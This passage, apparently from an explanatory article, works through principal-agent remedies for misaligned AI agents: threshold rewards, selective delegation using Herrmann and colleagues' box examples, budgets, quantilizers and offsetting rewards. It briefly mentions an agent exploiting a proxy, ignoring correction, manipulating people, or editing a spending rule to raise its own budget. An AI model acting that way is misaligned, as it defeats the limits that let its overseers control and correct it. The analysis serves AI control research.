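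The proof assumes that the designer knows the user's true values, but in practice the designer has only an estimate learned from data. How much this matters depends on the error. Suppose one answer in a thousand is nonsense that the learned reward mistakenly values at 10. A model given the learned reward directly would produce the nonsense 87% of the time. With the threshold reward and B = 3, it would do so less than 1% of the time, because a mistaken 10 counts for no more than a genuine 2. The threshold reward can do worse than the direct method when the error is about common answers. If the user actually preferred the left-leaning answer and the learned reward ranked the two answers in the wrong order, the direct method would still give the preferred answer 77% of the time, compared with 31% for the threshold reward.

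### Choosing which problems to delegate

A principal that can't correct or restrain an agent well enough can still choose which decisions to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal would delegate every possible decision only if, after learning what the agent believes and wants, it would agree with the agent's ranking of any two options. For example, the agent that overvalued advertising by 20% would choose 12 units over 10, which leaves the principal 2 worse off. A principal that delegates everything has to accept that choice. But the same agent would choose 10 units over 20, as the principal would, so its distortion does no harm in that decision.

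In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the agent knows more than the principal, Alice. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so on her own Alice leaves it shut and gets nothing.

Bob, who would decide for Alice, first learns one amount that is not in the box. If he shared her aims, he would open the box only after ruling out the −$400, and she would make about $29 on average. But Bob judges amounts by their square roots, so he counts −$400 as −20, $100 as 10 and $225 as 15. After ruling out the $25, he expects a positive result and opens the box, although the remaining amounts average −$25. This mistake costs Alice about $6 on average and leaves her with about $23, so she should still delegate, but pay Bob no more than that. If she paid him $50, as Herrmann and colleagues have her do, she would lose about $27 on average,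 although they conclude that she comes out ahead.

An agent may also have choices that the principal lacks. In another example, Alice can reach three boxes and makes 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and aims but can also reach two better boxes, and makes 1.9. Alice could therefore accept a bias in Bob that lowered her return by up to 1.23 per decision. An agent's extra choices can also be a reason not to delegate, because an AI system may be able to manipulate people or start high-stakes negotiations that the principal would never have faced.

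Herrmann and colleagues propose a score for comparing an agent with a principal when the two face different choices. The score counts each missed opportunity twice, as an error and as a gain that didn't happen, so it can rank the wrong one higher. Comparing the principal's average results with and without delegation avoids this problem. If similar decisions recur, the principal can estimate these averages by delegating some of them and not others. This is a reasonable way to test an agent that books hotels, but not one that would run a power grid, where a bad decision during the test could do serious harm.

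### What the principal has to know

| Remedy | What the principal must know | What happens if it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for resources | How much of the cost the agent ignores | The agent spends too much or gives up too early |
| Hard budget | The most that the task should cost | The agent wastes the budget or leaves work unfinished |
| Quantilizer | A set of ordinary actions that rarely do harm | Up to 1/q times a larger harm than expected |
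| Target | The right result for everything that matters | The agent achieves the wrong result |
| Penalty for straying | A good reference policy and how well the proxy tracks the goal under it | The agent keeps old faults or exploits the proxy |
| Uncertain objective | A range of possible objectives that includes the true one | The agent ignores correction |
| Offsetting reward | The user's values and the model's bias | The model moves further from what the user wants |
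| Selective delegation | The agent's aims, accuracy and reach for one kind of problem | The principal would have done better alone |

With budgets and quantilizers, the principal needs to know the least about the agent, since their bounds hold for any distorted objective, but they also block some good choices. A charge or an offsetting reward leaves the agent free to use what it knows, but the principal has to estimate the distortion, and people tend to underestimate it in AI systems. Holmström's cap falls in between, because it holds whatever the agent wants, but the principal needs to know the bias to set the cap well.

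A principal can combine a correction that may be wrong with a limit that holds even if it is. The coding agent could face both the 90-cent charge and a $10 budget. If it ignores a tenth less of the cost than its developer thinks, it will stop slightly too early. If it badly misjudges its chance of success, it will waste at most $10. The agent must not be able to raise the budget, so a prepaid card is more likely to work than a spending rule in a file that the agent can edit.
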